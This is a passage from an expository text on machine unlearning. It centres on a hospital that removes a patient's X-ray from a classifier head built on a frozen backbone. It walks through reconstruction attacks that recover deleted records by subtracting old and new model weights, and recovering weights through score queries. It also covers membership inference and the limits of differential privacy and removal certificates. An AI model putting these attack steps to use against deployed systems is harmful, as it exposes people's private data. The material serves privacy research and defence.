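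To subtract an X-ray's contribution, the hospital needs the exact features it originally added. It can run the X-ray through the backbone again, provided the backbone and image preprocessing haven't changed, or it can cache the features when the X-ray first arrives. Caching also works if the backbone's output varies randomly between runs. Without cached features, the hospital has to subtract the contribution before erasing the image, because it can't recompute the features afterwards. If it did cache the features, it has to erase them too after the subtraction.

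The result is exact only relative to the settings and backbone that the head's training took as given. If the hospital tuned γ on an archive that included the patient's X-ray, or rescaled its features using averages over that archive, her X-ray influenced those settings, and subtraction leaves them unchanged. Subtraction doesn't change the backbone either, and Quan and colleagues write that their results do not address "information stored inside a backbone trained end-to-end on revocable data".

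In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026) recommend ridge updates where a linear head of modest size is accurate, and offer a non-linear alternative for other cases. The alternative sorts similar feature vectors into bins and stores sums and counts of a simpler model's errors in each bin, so deletion is still subtraction. The simpler model is trained on a small random part of the data, 0.5% in their main tests, and deleting one of those examples forces a rebuild. The version that deletes only labels came within two percentage points of a standard exact method on 11 of 15 datasets. Deleting a patient's image as well requires a second version, which is less accurate.

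### Recovering the deleted X-ray

Call the old head w⁺ and the new one w⁻. The equations that define them are

(S + γI) w⁺ = G

(S − ffᵀ + γI) w⁻ = G − fy

Subtracting the second from the first and collecting terms gives

(S + γI)(w⁺ − w⁻) = (y − f·w⁻) f

The factor in front of f on the right is a single number, the new head's error in predicting the deleted label. So multiplying the difference between the heads by the old matrix gives a vector exactly in the direction of the deleted features.

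In the example, the difference between the heads is (−0.083, 0.042). Multiplying it by the matrix with rows (15, 6) and (6, 4) gives (−1, −0.333), which is −⅓ times (3, 1). The attacker knows that the last feature is always 1, so he divides by the last entry and gets (3, 1), the features of the deleted X-ray. The new head gives (3, 1) a score of 2.333, and adding the factor of −0.333 gives the deleted label, 2. The attack fails only if the new head already predicts the deleted label perfectly, in which case the two heads are identical.

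Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) developed this attack in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*. Their attacker sees both heads but not the training data, so he can't compute S. He estimates it from public examples of the same kind and ignores the penalty. In the three-point example, ignoring the penalty would turn (3, 1) into (2.44, 1). This error is large because a penalty of 1 is substantial next to three data points. With thousands of examples and a modest penalty, the error is small.

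An attacker who contributed some of the training data doesn't need public examples. He deletes his own points one at a time and records the head after each deletion. He then knows everything in the equation except S + γI, and each deletion gives him one more equation for it. For a head with 768 features, 768 deletions are generally enough to solve for the whole matrix, which he can then use on other people's deletions.

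Bertran and colleagues tested the attack on income records from the 2018 American Community Survey for New York, California and Texas. They deleted one person's record, retrained the ridge model completely, and tried to reconstruct the record from the weights from before and after the deletion. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, although the models explained only about 30% of the variation in income. But a leading membership-inference attack, which tries to tell whether a given person was in the training data, performed close to random guessing on the same survey data when it had access to only one linear model.

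The attack extends to logistic heads because the gradient of one example's loss is again a multiple of its features. The attacker replaces S + γI with an estimate of the Hessian. The result is only approximate, for the same reason that the Newton step is. On the income data, the attack still beat two simple guesses: the average public record and the public record whose prediction had changed most. Against a support vector machine on transformed features, it did about as well as the better guess.

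Bertran and colleagues also attacked image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, clothing photographs and CIFAR-10. Some classifiers used raw pixels, and others used 4,096 random Fourier features, a fixed random transformation of the image. In every setting, the reconstructions were closer to the deleted images than either guess was. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were only 40% to 50% accurate, so the attack can work even on inaccurate models.

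### From features back to an image

With a frozen backbone, the attack recovers the features f = φ(x), a list of 768 numbers, and the attacker must still reconstruct the X-ray x from them. If he knows φ, he can start with a random image, run it through the backbone, compare the result with f, and adjust the image until the two match. A frozen public backbone helps him because he can download the network the hospital used and knows that it did not change between the two heads.

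Random Fourier features are much simpler than a pretrained network, so the image results of Bertran and colleagues don't show whether this search would work on the hospital's backbone. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on this in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*. They trained small neural-network heads on the features of 100 photographs, either of food or of animals and plants, recovered some of those features from a single head's weights, and turned them back into images. For ViT and the original DINO, many of the images clearly resembled the training photographs. DINOv2 was harder to invert. For CLIP, the direct search failed, so they used an image generator instead, which often got the kind of object right but not the details. Each inversion took about half an hour on one graphics processor.

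Oz and colleagues worked with a head trained on 100 images, which made recovery easier because such a head depends heavily on each image. But they had only one version of the head, so the features they recovered were less accurate than those two ridge heads can provide. Together, the two papers make it likely that an attacker could get a rough likeness of a deleted image from a ridge head on some modern backbones. Neither paper tested the whole attack from start to finish, and neither used X-rays.

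The attacker may not need to reconstruct the image. If he suspects that a particular X-ray was the deleted one, he can run it through the backbone and compare its features with the recovered ones. He could also apply other classifiers to the recovered features, such as one for a disease the hospital's head was never trained to detect.

### Why retraining and the noise term don't help

Bertran and colleagues retrained every model from scratch, so a better deletion procedure would not stop the attack. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that any definition of unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies permits a differencing attack. If a curator publishes a sum, deletes Alice's number and publishes the new sum, anyone who saw both sums can subtract to find her number. The same problem affects much larger systems. In *Breaking the Gold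 Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) extracted deleted text from language models after exact retraining.

Deletions can also expose people who never requested one. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, when someone with a value above the median leaves, the published median can move to another person's exact value. They also construct a task that an algorithm can solve once with differential privacy. But perfect retraining after each deletion request lets an attacker who controls only a few records reconstruct almost the whole dataset.

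The secret tilt b in the logistic scheme does not hide the difference between the heads. The hospital draws b once, at training, and the Newton step only adds H⁻¹Δ to the existing weights, so both heads contain the effect of the same b. That effect cancels when the attacker subtracts one head from the other, leaving exactly H⁻¹Δ. He can estimate H from public data because he knows the old weights.

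The three-point example shows the cancellation in numbers. Suppose the hospital adds a tilt of b = (1, −1), so the right-hand sides of the equations become G − b. The old head is now (0.167, 1.25) and the new one is (0, 1.333), both quite different from the heads without the tilt. But multiplying their difference by the same matrix gives (2, 0.667), which is ⅔ times (3, 1).

A fresh draw of b would protect the patient much better. If the hospital retrained the logistic head with a new tilt b′, the attacker's calculation would give roughly Δ + b − b′. With 768 features and σ = 1, the noise b − b′ has a typical length of about 39, while the patient's gradient has length at most 1. However, the scheme draws a new b only when the budget runs out, which it is designed to make rare.

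None of this contradicts the certificate, which compares one updated head with one retrained head and doesn't cover an observer who also has the old one. Shang and colleagues distinguish this pointwise guarantee from a pathwise one, which covers the whole sequence of published heads. Pathwise certification doesn't prevent the leak either, because it compares the published sequence with the one that repeated retraining would have produced, which also leaks. A ridge head with exact deletion meets the pathwise definition with ε = 0 and no noise, but its successive versions still reveal each deleted example.

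### Keeping the versions apart

The attack needs both heads, so the hospital can prevent it by never letting anyone obtain both. But *TRACE* (2026), which describes a similar attack on language models, lists ordinary reasons why operators keep old versions: rollback, auditing, debugging and gradual deployment. Old ledgers also expose the deleted record, because subtracting S after a deletion from S before it gives ffᵀ. In the example, the last row of ffᵀ is (3, 1), which is the deleted X-ray's vector f. A hospital that honours a deletion request should therefore also erase or lock away earlier heads and ledger backups.

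In the protocol of Quan and colleagues, the clients are hospitals, and the server broadcasts the new head to all of them after every request. Each hospital therefore has both the old and new heads. It also has the shared backbone and an archive of similar X-rays from which to estimate S, so it has everything the attack requires. The server doesn't need the attack, because a client that deletes a single X-ray sends ffᵀ to the server. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics can leak information about features and labels, and suggest secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum over all clients. Secure aggregation hides nothing when only one client has a change to report, and clients still receive every new head.

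Updating the head less often helps somewhat, because the attacker sees a weighted mixture of the deleted examples instead of each one. If the second and third X-rays are deleted together, the same calculation gives (4, 1.667), or (2.4, 1) after dividing by the last entry, which matches neither X-ray. But a ten-class head gives the attacker up to ten different mixtures of the same examples, so small batches are weak protection, and batching comes with no guarantee.

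The hospital can also keep the head on its own server and return only predictions. If it returns exact scores, though, an attacker can still recover the head. Each score is a weighted sum of features he can compute, plus an intercept, so scores from 769 suitable images are enough to solve for the 768 weights and the intercept. He would do this once before the deletion and once after. Returning only a yes or no makes the weights much harder to recover, though an attacker with many queries can still narrow them down.

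Differential privacy offers an actual guarantee. A privately trained model needs no removal step. As *Less Noise, Same Certificate* points out, its owner therefore doesn't have to publish a second version, and the attacker has nothing to compare. But private training reduces accuracy, and the protection weakens as people leave. After ten deletions, a model trained with ε = 0.1 guarantees only ε = 1. Once the hospital does retrain, the privacy losses of the two versions add up, and Cohen and colleagues point out that keeping a series of releases private can be far harder than protecting a single one.

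## When the backbone was trained on the deleted data

Even if the hospital removes the influence of the patient's X-ray from its head exactly, the X-ray may still influence the model through the backbone. Hospitals sometimes release de-identified images for research. The public collection MIMIC-CXR, for example, contains many chest X-rays with their written reports, and developers of chest X-ray networks have good reason to train on it. If the patient's hospital released its archive in the same way a few years ago, the backbone's developer may have trained on her X-ray, which would then have shaped the weights of both the backbone and the head.

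A head certificate compares the updated head with a head retrained on the same backbone. If the backbone was also trained on the patient's X-ray, the whole model has to be compared with a new backbone and head, both trained without the X-ray. The hospital therefore has to find out what data the backbone was trained on before it can tell the patient what the certificate means for her.

If the backbone's training data did not include her X-ray, the head certificate covers the whole model. The developer would have produced the same backbone without it, so the updated model and the retrained reference can differ only in their heads, and the certificate limits that difference. This holds even if the backbone's training involved randomness, because the limit applies to every backbone training could have produced.

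### Checking the backbone's training data

Dates can sometimes show that a backbone was not trained on the deleted data. A backbone published in 2023, for example, cannot have learned from an X-ray taken in 2024. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses Wikipedia articles created after 2020 for a similar reason, because its experiments needed text that was not in the pretraining data of the language model GPT-J 6B.

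For older images, the hospital depends on what the developer discloses, which may be very little. Google's JFT, a collection of 4 billion labelled web images, is proprietary, so outsiders can't search it. *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2024) describes two studies of private training that used JFT as the "public" dataset and ImageNet as the "private" one, even though any researcher can download ImageNet and almost nobody can download JFT. JFT also contained parts of ImageNet, and the researchers had to remove near-duplicates before using the two together. Someone with less access to JFT would not have known about the overlap.

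The hospital can also test the model itself with a membership-inference attack. *Inside the Black Box* (2024) considers an attacker who can only send text to a classifier and read its predictions. The attacker wants to know whether a certain text was in the pretraining data of the classifier's language encoder, even though fine-tuning has since changed the encoder's weights. The hospital is in a better position because it has the backbone's weights. But Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2024) warn in *Advancing Differential Privacy* that the failure of one attack reveals nothing about how a system would stand up to others. The test can therefore give the hospital a reason to withhold the certificate, but a negative result can't justify issuing it.

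The hospital may also have let the X-ray influence the backbone itself. It might have fine-tuned the downloaded network on its own archive before freezing it, or tried five backbones on the archive and kept the most accurate, in which case her X-ray could have changed which one it kept. Cummings and colleagues discuss the same problem in differential privacy. A developer who trains several models on private data to find the best settings uses up some privacy each time, but most papers count only the final training run. Choosing the backbone with someone else's public X-rays would avoid the problem.

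### A backbone trained with differential privacy

Suppose the developer did use her X-ray but trained the backbone with differential privacy. The hospital can then leave the backbone alone and still give her a guarantee for the whole model. Theorem 5 of Guo and colleagues covers this case. If the backbone's training is (ε_DP, δ_DP)-differentially private, and the head's removal procedure is (ε_CR, δ_CR)-certified, then the two together give certified removal with

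ε = ε_DP + ε_CR and δ = δ_DP + δ_CR

The proof multiplies two limits. Differential privacy ensures that leaving out her X-ray changes the probability of any particular backbone by at most a factor of e^ε_DP. For a given backbone, the head certificate limits the change in the probability of any particular head to a factor of e^ε_CR. The probability of the pair therefore changes by at most a factor of e^(ε_DP + ε_CR). The δ terms allow for the small chance that either limit fails.

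If both parts have ε = 1, the total is 2. An observer trying to tell removal from retraining could then be right up to 88% of the time, compared with 73% for the head certificate alone. The hospital can reduce the head's share to zero by retraining the head or using a ridge head, but it can't reduce the backbone's share without replacing the backbone.

As with any privately trained model, the backbone's share also grows with every deletion, so removing a patient with six X-rays in its training data uses six times ε_DP. Cummings and colleagues note that research often assumes one data point per person, which isn't always true. Retraining the head resets the removal budget from the Newton updates, but the backbone's total keeps rising for as long as the hospital uses it.

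Guo and colleagues tested the combination on SVHN, a dataset of digits cut from photographs of house numbers. They planned for ten removals, so they trained a small convolutional network with a tenth of ε_DP per image, for a total of ε_DP. They took features from its second-to-last layer and trained ten logistic heads on them, one per digit, with the usual random tilt. The Newton updates for ten removals added roughly a tenth of ε_DP to the total.

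For comparison, they trained a similar network with differential privacy throughout, including the final layer, so it needed no removal step.

| Total ε of about 0.1, ten removals | Private backbone, removable head | Fully private network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.2% | 22.7% |

Random guessing among ten digits is right 10% of the time, so the fully private network had learned very little. One removal from the heads took 0.27 seconds, while retraining the network took more than an hour and a half.

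The removable heads did better because they needed much less noise, only enough to hide the small error of the Newton updates. Guo and colleagues add that a head trained with so little noise can partly correct for noisy features. At this setting the backbone's privacy budget was only about 0.01 per image, so it probably learned little about digits, and much of the accuracy must have come from training the heads. The removable heads' advantage was greatest at strict settings like this one.

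Ten removals is few compared with the more than 10,000 supported by the LSUN head described earlier. That head could support so many because Guo and colleagues treated its backbone as public and counted no privacy loss for it. To support 10,000 removals at a total of ε = 1, a private backbone would need an ε below 0.0001 per image, and it probably could not learn anything useful at that level.

Even at far looser settings, training a large network privately from scratch costs a great deal of accuracy. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini give these figures for ImageNet:

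| Training method | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only, without differential privacy | – | 86.7% |
| ImageNet only, with differential privacy | 8 | 39.4% |
| Pretraining on 4 billion web images, then private training on ImageNet | 1 | 86.8% |

The guarantee in the middle row is also very weak. At ε = 8, an observer could be right 99.97% of the time under the definition. The last row shows why researchers usually pretrain without differential privacy and apply it only afterwards. This recovers all the lost accuracy but doesn't protect the people in the 4 billion web images.

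### A backbone trained without differential privacy

If the developer trained the backbone in the ordinary way on data that included her X-ray, no useful guarantee can cover the backbone and the head together.

The argument is shortest if training is deterministic, so that the same data always give the same backbone. Let φ₁ be the backbone trained with her X-ray and φ₀ the one trained without it, and suppose they differ at all. The definition of certified removal applies to every set T of possible models, so let T be all the models whose backbone is φ₁. The hospital's updated model belongs to T with probability 1, because the hospital did not change the backbone. A fully retrained model belongs to T with probability 0. The definition requires

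1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ

so δ must be 1 however large ε is, and a guarantee with δ = 1 promises nothing. The quality of the head's update makes no difference here. Exact deletion from a ridge head fails in the same way as a rough approximation would.

Training a large network usually involves some randomness, such as in the starting weights and the order of the images. Training might therefore produce the same backbone with or without her X-ray, so the probabilities need not be 1 and 0. But the hospital still keeps the original backbone. For the whole model to meet the definition, every property of that backbone must have been about as likely without her X-ray as with it. The same must hold for every possible dataset and every example in it, which is the definition of differential privacy. So if the hospital releases the backbone and leaves it unchanged, it can certify removal from the whole model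 only if the backbone was trained with differential privacy.

An artificial example shows that the head certificate can be correct even when the backbone reveals that it was trained on the deleted data. Suppose a backbone has 768 features, and the last equals 1 for every image in the backbone's training data and 0 for every other image. The hospital deletes the patient's X-ray from a ridge head, with ε = 0. Anyone who has the backbone and a copy of her X-ray can still run the X-ray through the backbone, see a 1 in the last position, and conclude that the developer trained on it. The head certificate is still correct because the updated head is identical to one retrained without her X-ray on the same 768 features, including the last.

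The marker can also affect the model's scores. If some of the hospital's other images carry it, the head may learn to give it a weight, say 0.5. Her X-ray then scores 0.5 higher than an X-ray that matches it in every other feature. Someone who sees only the scores could detect that difference, even though the head no longer depends on her X-ray.

Real backbones don't have such a clear marker, and a model without a guarantee isn't necessarily exploitable. The argument with φ₁ and φ₀ assumes an observer who knows exactly what the backbone would have been without her X-ray. Few people could find that out, because they would have to retrain a large network on the developer's data.

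Attacks on real models are better evidence of a practical risk. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs only query access to the fine-tuned model. Networks memorise some of their pretraining examples, which affects their predictions even on a new task, and the attack trains a second classifier to recognise this effect. It identified pretraining examples in both image and language tasks. The tests included models fine-tuned with differential privacy, which protects only the fine-tuning data.

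The hospital's best option is probably to use another backbone whose developer did not have her X-ray, such as one trained on everyday photographs. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini describe experiments in which Berrada and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet-21K or JFT and then trained privately on two collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Accuracy came reasonably close to the best non-private results. The experiments did not compare this approach with private training from scratch, so they don't show how much the everyday photographs helped. But they suggest that the hospital could avoid backbones trained on chest X-rays without losing much accuracy.

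### Releasing only the combined model

The argument about φ₁ and φ₀ assumes that an observer can inspect the backbone. If the operator releases the backbone and head only as a single combined model, the observer can't, and changing the head may be enough. *Provable Unlearning in Topic Modeling and Downstream Tasks* (Wei, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind for topic models, which are among the simplest language models.

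A topic model ignores word order and treats each document as a mixture of topics, such as sports and politics. For a vocabulary of n words and r topics, pretraining produces an n × r matrix A, which serves as the backbone. Each column of A lists how often each word occurs in one topic. Multiplying a document's word counts x by A gives r features, one per topic. The head w gives each feature a weight, and the document's score is the weighted sum x·Aw.

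Because both steps are multiplications, the operator can multiply A by w in advance and publish only the product B = Aw, a list with one weight per word. B gives the same scores as A and w, but it doesn't show the topics separately.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has two words, "goal" and "vote". In the sports topic, 80% of the words are "goal" and 20% are "vote". In the politics topic, the shares are 30% and 70%. A head of (1, −1) gives sports a weight of 1 and politics a weight of −1, so "goal" gets a weight of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and "vote" gets 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5.

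Now a newspaper asks the operator to delete some of its articles from the pretraining data. Suppose that retraining without them would change the sports topic to 70% "goal" and 30% "vote", and leave the politics topic and the head as they were. The retrained product would be (0.4, −0.4). The operator can produce the same weights from the old topics by choosing a new head v that satisfies

0.8v₁ + 0.3v₂ = 0.4

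0.2v₁ + 0.7v₂ = −0.4

The solution is (0.8, −0.8). This compensating head cancels the change that the articles made to the topics. Anyone who sees only B gets the weights that retraining would have given, although the operator has not changed A.

In general, the compensating head is v = A⁺A′w′. Here A′ and w′ are the topics and head that retraining would produce, and A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, which picks the head whose product with A comes closest to A′w′. The operator doesn't know A′ and w′, since the purpose of the method is to avoid retraining, and so has to estimate them:

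1. Subtract the deleted documents from a table of how often each pair of words occurs together.
2. Use a Newton step to update each word's division among the topics, which gives an estimate of A′.
3. Use another Newton step to update the head for these new topics, which gives an estimate of w′.
4. Calculate v from the two estimates and add Gaussian noise to hide the remaining error.

The table of word pairs does what the ledger does for a ridge head. Its size depends on the vocabulary, not the number of documents.

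With two words and two topics, a compensating head always exists if the topics differ. A real vocabulary has many more words than there are topics, so usually no head compensates exactly. Suppose "win" and "lose" are equally common within each of the old topics. Then every head on those topics gives the two words equal weights. If retraining would have given them different weights, no choice of v can reproduce the difference, and the equal weights in B are a trace of the old corpus.

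Wei and colleagues prove that the noisy head they compute is nearly indistinguishable from the best compensating head, v, but not that the published B is nearly indistinguishable from the product that retraining would give. The two claims are equivalent only when the retrained product can be written as a combination of the old topics.

The method stops working if the operator publishes A and w separately, because the old A still reflects the deleted articles and no change to w can alter that. In Theorem 3 of Wei and colleagues, which covers this case, the operator updates A, adds noise to it, and then fits a new head to the noisy topics. The new head needs no separate proof, because anything calculated from an A that meets the guarantee also meets it. But the operator needs the labelled documents again for every deletion request, and each round of noise makes the topics less accurate.

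Wei and colleagues also compare how many documents the operator can delete in each case before the model's performance suffers. They call this number the deletion capacity. For m pretraining documents, and leaving out constants, it is at least

m/(r²√(nr)) if the operator publishes A

mq/(r√(nr)) if the operator publishes only B

where q is the share of the corpus that belongs to the rarest topic the task uses. The second expression is larger by a factor of qr. With 100 topics and a task whose rarest topic makes up 10% of the corpus, the operator can delete ten times as many documents. If the task needs a topic that makes up only 1%, the gain disappears.

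Rare topics matter so much because their word frequencies are estimated from few documents. Deleting some of those documents can change the frequencies a lot. An operator who publishes A has to add enough noise to cover the worst case. A classifier for sports and politics gives a rare topic such as beekeeping little or no weight, so errors in that topic barely affect B.

The factor of ten describes how the bounds scale and is a poor guide to any particular corpus. The constants are unspecified, and the formal theorems also limit both capacities to a fixed multiple of 0.001m/r², whatever the task. If the constants are 1, the vocabulary has 10,000 words, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, this limit reduces the gain from ten to about three, and the corpus would need ten million documents before the bound for B allowed even one deletion. These are only lower bounds, so the true capacity may well be higher.

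**Why the hospital can't copy the method.** Compensation works for topic models because A enters the score only through multiplication by w. In a deep network, the features φ(x) are a non-linear function of the image. The hospital can produce any weighted sum of its 768 existing features by changing the head. Retraining the backbone would change the features, and in general no weighted sum of the old ones matches the retrained model's scores on every image.

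A deep network also can't be multiplied out into a short list of weights that hides the backbone, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer needs the weights of φ. The hospital would have to keep the combined model on a server and answer queries to avoid releasing φ, but the attack of Abascal and colleagues works through queries.

Wei and colleagues consider releasing only B more realistic, because they see little reason to use the fine-tuned A without its head, or the head without A. That is reasonable for one topic model with one task. But developers publish frozen backbones so that other people can train their own heads on them, which is how the hospital got its backbone. The hospital can't hide a network that anyone can download. Even with a topic model, an operator who publishes products for many tasks gradually reveals A. Once there are as many independent tasks as topics,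 the products together reveal every combination of topics that A can express.

### Whose data count as public

Guo and colleagues exempted the LSUN backbone from removal because they counted its training data, including the billion Instagram pictures, as public. "Public" could mean that anyone can see a picture, or that nobody has a claim over how others use it. Only the second meaning would justify leaving the backbone out of the certificate.

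The paper's introduction raises the question of what should happen to the many image models trained on Flickr users' photographs when a user wants her data removed. An Instagram user who deletes her account could ask the same about ResNeXt-101, the backbone used for LSUN. The head certificate is sound for someone whose photograph is only in LSUN, but it doesn't cover the Instagram user, because her pictures were used to train the backbone without differential privacy.

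Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini question whether researchers should treat web data as free of privacy claims. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on its customers' messages with a very strict ε of 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. A customer, Peter W., starts typing a sentence about his phone number, and the model fills in the correct number. The company can truthfully reply that it kept its promise, because the number came from GPT-2's pretraining data. Peter had once included it in a technical report to the government. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 does reproduce his number.

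Peter chose to publish his number for a limited purpose, but other people never meant their data to be online. GPT-2's training data also included a transcript of several thousand chat messages about sensitive political topics, whose writers probably didn't know anyone had recorded them. In another reported case, a programmer accidentally uploaded the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. A coding assistant trained on the file reproduced the key, and another user took money from the wallet.

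Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini argue that training can do harm in these cases even though the data was already public, because a model can spread information far beyond the place where it was first posted. They compare this to doxing, where gathering scattered personal details and posting them in one place does harm even if every detail was already available.

Cummings and colleagues argue for using public data because private training loses more accuracy than necessary when developers are too cautious about what counts as private. For example, a patient's description of her symptoms may be sensitive, but its grammar is not, and a model can learn grammar from public text. They define public data as data not subject to privacy constraints, including data scraped from publicly available sources. The ImageNet figures show how much accuracy is at stake. But they also warn in the same review that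 some web data went online illegally or without the owner's knowledge, and Kamath is an author of both papers. The disagreement is mostly about which data to treat as public.

Web data may also carry a weaker expectation of privacy. Someone who posts holiday pictures on an open Instagram account expects strangers to look at them, while a patient who has an X-ray taken does not. This is a fair reason to treat the two differently, and Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini accept that sources vary and consider Wikipedia, for example, a low risk. However, a removal request is only partly about the expectation of privacy. The Instagram user may want to withdraw her pictures even if she never thought of them as secret. No update to the head can certify the removal of her pictures or the patient's X-ray if they changed the backbone.

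Withdrawing a dataset doesn't change the backbones already trained on it, either. Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million web pictures from which researchers drew CIFAR-10, was withdrawn because it contained offensive images. LAION-5B, a much larger collection, was taken down after its creators learned that it had indexed child sexual abuse material.

More recent papers have not settled the dispute. According to *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), the assumption that pretraining data are harmless becomes "increasingly dubious" as they come to resemble the private data, but that is also when pretraining is expected to help most. The hospital faces this trade-off because a backbone trained on chest X-rays is likely to be the most accurate and also the most likely to have learned from the hospital's patients.

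*Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) reports that designers of private algorithms still commonly assume they have a relevant public dataset, and proposes surrogate datasets as an alternative for tabular data. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* explicitly requires that the private data were not in the pretraining corpus. Research on using public data continues, for example in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026).

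Checking for overlap protects the hospital's patient, because the hospital learns whether her X-ray was also in the backbone's training data. It doesn't help people like Peter W. or the Instagram user, whose data were only in the pretraining set. For them, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini suggest pretraining on carefully selected data, asking people for explicit consent, or pretraining with differential privacy. Consent would answer much of the objection to web data, but people can change their minds. If someone did, and the developer had trained without differential privacy, the backbone would still depend on that person's data, and no change to the head could certify the removal.

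## Why a certificate for the head says nothing about concepts

Suppose the hospital has established that the backbone's developer never had the patient's X-ray. Exact deletion from a ridge head then removes the patient's influence from the whole model, and the hospital can give her the strongest possible certificate, with ε = 0. Neither this certificate nor any other head certificate can settle the privacy officer's request to stop people from inferring a patient's sex from the stored features. A head certificate compares two models that share a backbone, and whether the features reveal sex depends only on the backbone.

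### The same backbone on both sides

Let w* be the original head, w⁻ the head after removal and w_R the head that retraining would give. Of all the quantities that depend on φ alone, the privacy officer would probably choose s(φ), the best accuracy that a linear probe for sex can reach on the features. To measure it, she needs the backbone, some X-rays and the patients' sexes, but not the hospital's head.

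1. Before the removal, the model is φ with w*, and the best probe accuracy is s(φ).
2. After the removal, the model is φ with w⁻, and the best probe accuracy is still s(φ).
3. The retrained reference is φ with w_R, and its best probe accuracy is also s(φ).

The certificate limits how far the updated model can differ from the retrained reference. Both models have the same probe accuracy, s(φ), whether it is 50% or 100%.

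The definition of certified removal gives the same result. Let T be the set of all models whose features let a probe tell men from women at least 90% of the time. If φ allows this, the updated model and the retrained one both belong to T with probability 1, and the definition requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 1 + δ. If φ doesn't allow it, both probabilities are 0, and the requirement is 0 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. Both inequalities hold even when ε and δ are zero. If the backbone had been trained on the deleted X-ray, one probability could be 1 and the other 0, which could break the guarantee. Here both models use the same φ, so the probabilities are equal and the certificate holds in either case. The privacy officer therefore can't use it to learn whether φ lets a probe tell men from women.

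The proofs also don't depend on what the features mean. For a logistic head, Guo and colleagues' proof uses only the limit on the features' length, and rescaling the features to meet it doesn't affect what a probe can find. Exact deletion from a ridge head doesn't need even that limit. The hospital could switch to a backbone with no trace of sex in its features, or to one with a feature that is 1 for men and 0 for women, and issue the same certificate with the same ε and δ. The backbone can still affect how many deletions the removal budget covers, because the data-dependent bound is computed from the features.

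Adding more noise during training wouldn't help the privacy officer either. The noise perturbs the head, and a probe trained to predict sex from the backbone's features doesn't use the head.

### Three classes on a triangle

A small example shows how much can survive an exact deletion. Suppose the hospital's archive has 100 X-rays each of healthy chests, collapsed lungs and fractures. The backbone returns two features and places every X-ray of a class at the same point. The three points are the corners of an equilateral triangle:

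- healthy: (1, 0)
- collapsed lung: (−0.5, 0.87)
- fracture: (−0.5, −0.87)

The hospital adds a constant 1 to each feature vector, as before, and trains a ridge head with γ = 1 and one output per class. The radiologists then ask it to delete all 100 fracture X-rays. The hospital removes them exactly by subtracting their contributions from S and G and solving for the head again.

| X-ray | Scores before deletion (healthy, collapsed, fracture) | Scores after deletion |
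|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.99, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.99, 0.00, 0 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.00, 0.99, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.99, 0 |
| Fracture | 0.00, 0.00, 0.99 | 0.20, 0.20, 0 |

Only fracture X-rays contributed to the fracture column of G, so the column and the fracture weights are now zero. Every X-ray therefore gets a fracture score of 0. The other two scores add up to about 0.4 or more everywhere in the triangle, so at least one of them is always above 0 and the head never predicts a fracture.

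Suppose someone has the backbone, the updated head and one X-ray that he knows shows a fracture. He runs the X-ray through φ and gets the features (−0.5, −0.87). He then finds one X-ray that the head classifies with high confidence as healthy and one that it classifies with high confidence as a collapsed lung, and records their features too. He gives each new X-ray the label of the nearest of these three points. Every fracture X-ray is at distance 0 from the fracture point and 1.73 from the other two, so one labelled example is enough to restore the ability to recognise all of them, including the 100 that the hospital deleted.

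Even without that example, he would see that the X-rays fall on three points and that the head has labels for only two, though he would not have the word "fracture" for the third.

If the backbone were hidden behind a server that returned scores, a user could still pick out fracture X-rays, because only they score 0.20 for both remaining classes.

The constant 1 also matters. Without it, the other two classes both score −0.98 on a fracture X-ray, because their weights point away from that corner. The fracture score is still 0, now the highest of the three. After an exact deletion of all the fracture data, both the head and the retrained reference would still report every fracture correctly. To prevent this, the radiologists would have to delete the fracture column as well. A head certificate therefore doesn't guarantee output suppression either, even when the hospital deletes every example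 of the class.

### Neural collapse

Real features scatter around their class means, so one example would usually be a less reliable guide. But some networks come surprisingly close to the triangle. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied image classifiers whose training continued long after they had stopped making errors on the training data. They used three families of networks and seven standard datasets, and trained 480 models in all. As training went on, they saw the last layer approach a simple pattern, which they named neural collapse:

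- The features of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
- Measured from their common centre, the class means become equally long and equally far apart. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1). The angle is 120° for three classes, which makes an equilateral triangle, and about 96° for ten.
- The head's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as the class mean.
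- The head ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

The last property is the nearest-mean rule from the example. Once a network has collapsed, anyone who knows the class means can classify inputs without the head.

Neural collapse concerns the classes that a network learned from labels. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), which looks for the pattern in language models, lists some of the conditions behind it, including that inputs with nearly identical features should belong to the same class and that training should continue past zero error. A hospital that puts a new head on a general-purpose backbone has no reason to expect the features of its X-rays to form a neat triangle. The argument about s(φ) applies to any backbone, with or without neural collapse, which only makes a deleted class especially easy to restore.

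### Turning one weight vector around

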